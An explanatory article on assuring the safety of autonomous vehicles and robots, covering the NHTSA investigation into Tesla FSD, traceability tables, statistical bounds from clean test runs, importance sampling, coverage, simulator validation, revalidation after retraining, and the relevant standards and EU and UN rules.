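Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, alert design and reducing false braking. Digital Trends still described the investigation as ongoing after a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that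 FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. If his account is correct, the car was relying on a sleeping driver to take over, so Tesla's tests should also cover drivers who don't respond to the alert.

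## From test results to evidence against the specification

Tesla's estimate that an update might have affected three of nine crashes is hard to judge without the tests behind it. To check a safety claim, an assessor needs traceability, the ability to follow the claim from a written requirement to the individual test runs that support it.

### Tracing one requirement

Suppose a warehouse robot must stop at least 0.3 metres from any obstacle, even when its sensor data are wrong. The table shows how this requirement applies to three parts of the robot, using invented results.

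| Part | Hazard | Fault model | Test | Result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | the robot acts on an old distance | the driver republishes the last reading with new timestamps for 0.3 to 2 s | 500 simulated approaches | no failures, lowest margin 0.04 m | longer freezes |
| Learned model | the camera network misses a pallet in fog | visibility of 3 to 20 m | 400 simulated approaches | 6 failures, all below 5 m | the robot now stops below 5 m, but its fog monitor may miss some fog |
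| Hardware | a corrupted weight makes the network misjudge a distance | one random bit flip in the stored weights | 1,000 HIL runs | no failures | bit flips in parts of the chip that the tool can't reach |

A requirement with no test in its row is a gap. A test that matches no requirement is either unnecessary or a sign that the specification is incomplete. In the fog row, the robot's safety now depends on its fog monitor, so the monitor needs its own requirement and tests. Every row should name the exact versions of the software, model and hardware, since the results apply only to those.

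### What a clean record proves

If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The 500 clean approaches in the software row therefore support only the claim that the robot fails in fewer than 0.6% of such approaches. To support "below 0.1%", testers need 3,000 clean runs. At 12 minutes a run, the figure used in the FaultGene estimate, that takes 600 hours on one hardware-in-the-loop rig. Each failure makes the same claim more expensive:

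| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Runs needed for "below 0.1%" | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,740 | 948 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 1,260 |

Testers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the bound looks good enough, they will sometimes reach such a bound by luck.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a robot makes 200 approaches a day and fails in 0.1% of them, it will hit something about every five days. But if the 0.1% covers only approaches with a sensor fault, and one approach in 1,000 has a fault, those failures will cause a collision about once every 5,000 days. Readers can't tell which rate applies if a report gives the percentage without the mix.

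Test runs can easily fail to be independent. For example, testers might get their 3,000 runs by repeating 30 warehouse layouts 100 times each. If the layout largely determines whether the robot fails, they have only about 30 independent results, and the bound is close to 10%. Runs from a search for failures don't count towards the 3,000, because they were selected for being dangerous.

### Importance sampling

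Importance sampling lets testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. If p(θ) is the probability of condition θ in normal use and q(θ) its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

P = (1/n) Σ fail(θᵢ) × p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ),

where fail(θᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. Every condition that can cause a failure must have some chance of appearing in the test, or the estimate will be too low.

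Suppose the rangefinder freezes at the braking point in 0.1% of approaches, and testers inject this freeze into half of 1,000 runs.

| Approach | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a freeze | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
| Without a freeze | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 approaches. A thousand ordinary runs would have included about one freeze and probably no failures.

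The estimated failure probability depends directly on the assumed 0.1% freeze rate. If the rangefinder freezes in 1% of approaches, the true failure probability is ten times as high, and further simulated runs would never reveal the mistake. Wrong assumptions about timing can cause even larger errors. In the earlier example of three frozen readings in a row, the failure probability was one in a million if freezes were independent and one in 120 if they came in bursts.

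The estimate can also look more precise than it is. The usual formula for its statistical error gives a range of 0.016% to 0.024%. But a single failure among the 500 approaches without a freeze would have added 0.2 percentage points, ten times the estimate. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for those approaches is 0.6%. The estimate is credible only if other evidence, such as long records of normal driving, shows that the robot rarely fails when its sensors work.

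It is safer to report how often the robot fails when a fault occurs (20% here) separately from the estimate of how often the fault occurs. Engineers can then correct the estimate when better field data arrive, without repeating the tests.

### Four kinds of coverage

A failure probability applies to the conditions that testers sampled. Coverage is the fraction of items on a list that they tried, so it depends heavily on which list they used.

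| Coverage of | What testers count | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | requirements with at least one test | a test in which the triggering fault never occurred |
| Faults | listed fault types and severities | a fault nobody listed, such as the A330's repeated spikes |
| Scenes | combinations of conditions in the operational design domain | a condition nobody used to define the scenes, such as a flood without rain |
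| Code | lines or branches that ran | missing checks and errors in a network's weights |

Requirement coverage is the best place to start because it shows which requirements have no evidence. Fault and scene coverage then show how varied the evidence is for the others. Code coverage mainly helps find handlers that never ran.

Each added condition multiplies the number of scenes to test. Five conditions, such as lighting, floor, load, speed and traffic, with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 scenes. Testing 20 faults in each scene would take 20,480 runs, or almost six months at 12 minutes per run. But 16 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values from different conditions. Testing the same 20 faults in those scenes would take 320 runs, or 64 hours.

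However, those 16 scenes contain only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values. A robot that fails only on a wet floor with a heavy load at high speed could pass all 16. The test has both 100% pair coverage and 1.6% scene coverage, so a coverage figure is meaningless without its list and counting rule.

### Checking the simulator against the real machine

Simulated results are evidence about a real robot only if the simulator predicts that robot's behaviour. Suppose 3,000 simulated runs all pass. Testers pick 50 of them at random and repeat them with a real robot and a soft obstacle, and all 50 pass. By the 3/n rule, up to 6% of the simulated passes could still fail on the real robot. The combined evidence therefore supports an upper bound of roughly 6% on the real failure probability, which is far weaker than the 0.1% bound from the simulator alone.

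Testers can learn more from the same 50 runs by comparing margins instead of passes. Suppose the real robot stops an average of 0.03 metres closer to the obstacle than the simulator predicts, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. A simulated margin of 0.10 metres then leaves plenty of room, but if the differences follow a normal distribution, the run with the 0.04-metre margin in the software row of the traceability table has about a one-in-six chance of failing in reality.

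The physical tests should include runs with small margins, randomly chosen passes and runs with clean sensors. Repeating only the simulated failures, as FADE did with a real car, shows how many of them are real but not how many failures the simulator missed. When a fault is too dangerous or too rare to stage, engineers can inject it into a real robot's data while the robot drives on a closed track, so that only the fault is artificial. Agreement between simulator and robot on a dry floor at 1 m/s is weak evidence that they will agree on a wet floor at 2 m/s, so the checks have to cover the conditions in which testers want to use the simulator.

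Regulators have begun to require such checks. New United Nations rules for automated driving make manufacturers show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026).

### What to rerun after a change

| Change | What may differ | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | any action, even on inputs that passed before | all tests of the model, closed-loop runs and monitor thresholds |
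| New compiler or lower precision | rounding and timing | recorded inputs through both versions, timing under full load, and runs with small margins |
| New sensor or mounting | noise, delay, field of view and typical faults | the fault list, perception tests, monitor thresholds and physical checks of the simulator |

Old test results sometimes still apply after a change. If a program built with a new compiler gives identical outputs on a large set of recordings and is no slower, rerunning a sample of closed-loop tests is usually enough. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so the full set of tests has to be rerun. The 3,000 clean runs came from a model that is no longer in use.

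This makes statistical claims hard to maintain for software that changes often. A team that releases a new model every two weeks has 336 hours between releases, so it needs at least two rigs running day and night to complete a 600-hour campaign each time.

Developers should keep every failure they find as a permanent regression test. But a model trained to fix those failures may have learned only those cases, so they should also test the new version on fresh cases drawn from the same mix of cases as before.

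### Voluntary standards

No standard sets a single number of test runs that is enough to show every agent is safe. The main standards for road vehicles divide safety work by what causes the hazard.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the standard grades risk by how bad the harm could be (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (exposure), and how easily people could avoid the harm (controllability). The standard then assigns a level from A (lowest) to D (highest), and a higher level calls for stricter development and testing.

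ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in a system's performance. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks, as well as faults that ISO 26262 already covers. Possenti and colleagues use the same division for sensor faults. In the traceability table, the republished old reading and the flipped bit fall under ISO 26262, and fog falls under ISO 21448. An agent that fails only when fog and a hardware fault coincide needs analysis under both standards.

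ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO concedes in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It has clauses on virtual and physical testing, confidence in development tools, and revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining. ISO already lists it for revision.

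UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision, including self-driving cars and lorries. It requires a safety case, which *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The manufacturer and an independent assessor both check the safety case. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, according to the OECD, and its scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" (UL Standards & Engagement, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*). A manufacturer that follows UL 4600 may therefore still have to defend its choice of 0.1% or any other target.

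### Binding law

Companies may follow these standards by choice or because a customer's contract requires it, but they are not laws. Three sets of binding rules matter most for the machines discussed here.

| Rules | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | driverless road vehicles | adopted in June 2026, binding where countries apply them |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | high-risk AI systems | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
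| EU Machinery Regulation | machines, including many industrial robots | AI requirements due to apply by August 2028 |

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation because countries belong to different treaties. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs.

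The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 15 sets no failure rate, fault list or test method, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in these provisions. "As resilient as possible" is difficult to test because almost any system could be made somewhat more resilient at a higher price.

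The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in water and electricity supply. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

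Article 15 will affect most cars, drones and industrial robots only indirectly. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on vehicles and aviation, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. For most purposes, the Act doesn't apply directly to AI in Section B products. EU institutions will instead write matching requirements into the law for each sector. For machinery, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028.

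High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that replaces a model to fix a problem with fog may therefore have to show that the whole system complies. This is reasonable from a tester's point of view, since the old results do not describe the new model, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements.

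### The dispute over very low failure rates

Concas and colleagues describe a calculation by Philip Koopman, one of Ballista's creators, and his co-authors. Suppose a million self-driving cars each drive for one hour a day, and society accepts one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days. That allows one catastrophic failure per billion hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that the cars meet this limit, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take more than 340 years to complete those hours.

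Aviation has the same problem even with large fleets. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours when data spikes caused the pitch-down on the Qantas flight. Even without that event, 28 million hours would have supported only the claim that such failures happen less than once in nine million hours, a bound about a hundred times weaker than once in a billion hours.

Simulation only partly answers this objection. Ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would need about three and a half years to cover three billion hours, and importance sampling could cut that to days. But the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed fault frequencies, and nobody can check either to one part in a billion. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would supply the data in about eight years, but by then people would already have been exposed to the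 risk and the software would have changed many times.

Koopman and colleagues also proposed UL 4600, a standard that calls for a safety case. A safety case is useful because it can combine evidence about separate parts of a system. Suppose a robot has two safeguards, either of which is enough to prevent a collision. Testers run each safeguard 3,000 times without a failure to show that neither fails more than once in 1,000 demands. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million demands. These 6,000 runs take 1,200 hours. Testing the complete robot to the same level would take three million runs, or 68 years on one rig.

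This argument depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If dust covers both sensors in one demand out of 10,000, the safeguards fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and testing each one separately would probably not reveal this. To rule out a shared failure that common, testers would need about 30,000 runs with both safeguards active.

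A safety case can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Airbus's analysis of the A330, for example, omitted repeated spikes from a single unit. The manufacturer usually writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Independent assessors can find weak steps in the argument, but they may overlook the same things the manufacturer did.

The two approaches work better together. Suppose a safety case convinces assessors with 90% confidence that the agent has no design fault the tests could trigger, and they assume nothing about how often it would fail if it did have one. The agent then completes n test runs without failing. A high failure rate would probably have caused a failure in those runs, and a very low one adds little risk to the next run, so the worst case is a rate of about 1/n. The chance that the next run fails is then at most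 about 0.04/n, or one in 75,000 after 3,000 clean runs. If the assessors are only 50% confident, this upper bound rises to about one in 11,000.

The calculation makes good use of limited testing, but the 90% is a judgement that the 3,000 runs can't confirm. Before the Qantas accident, Airbus's engineers had concluded that their filter could handle any failure of a single unit, so they would probably have chosen a figure well above 90%.
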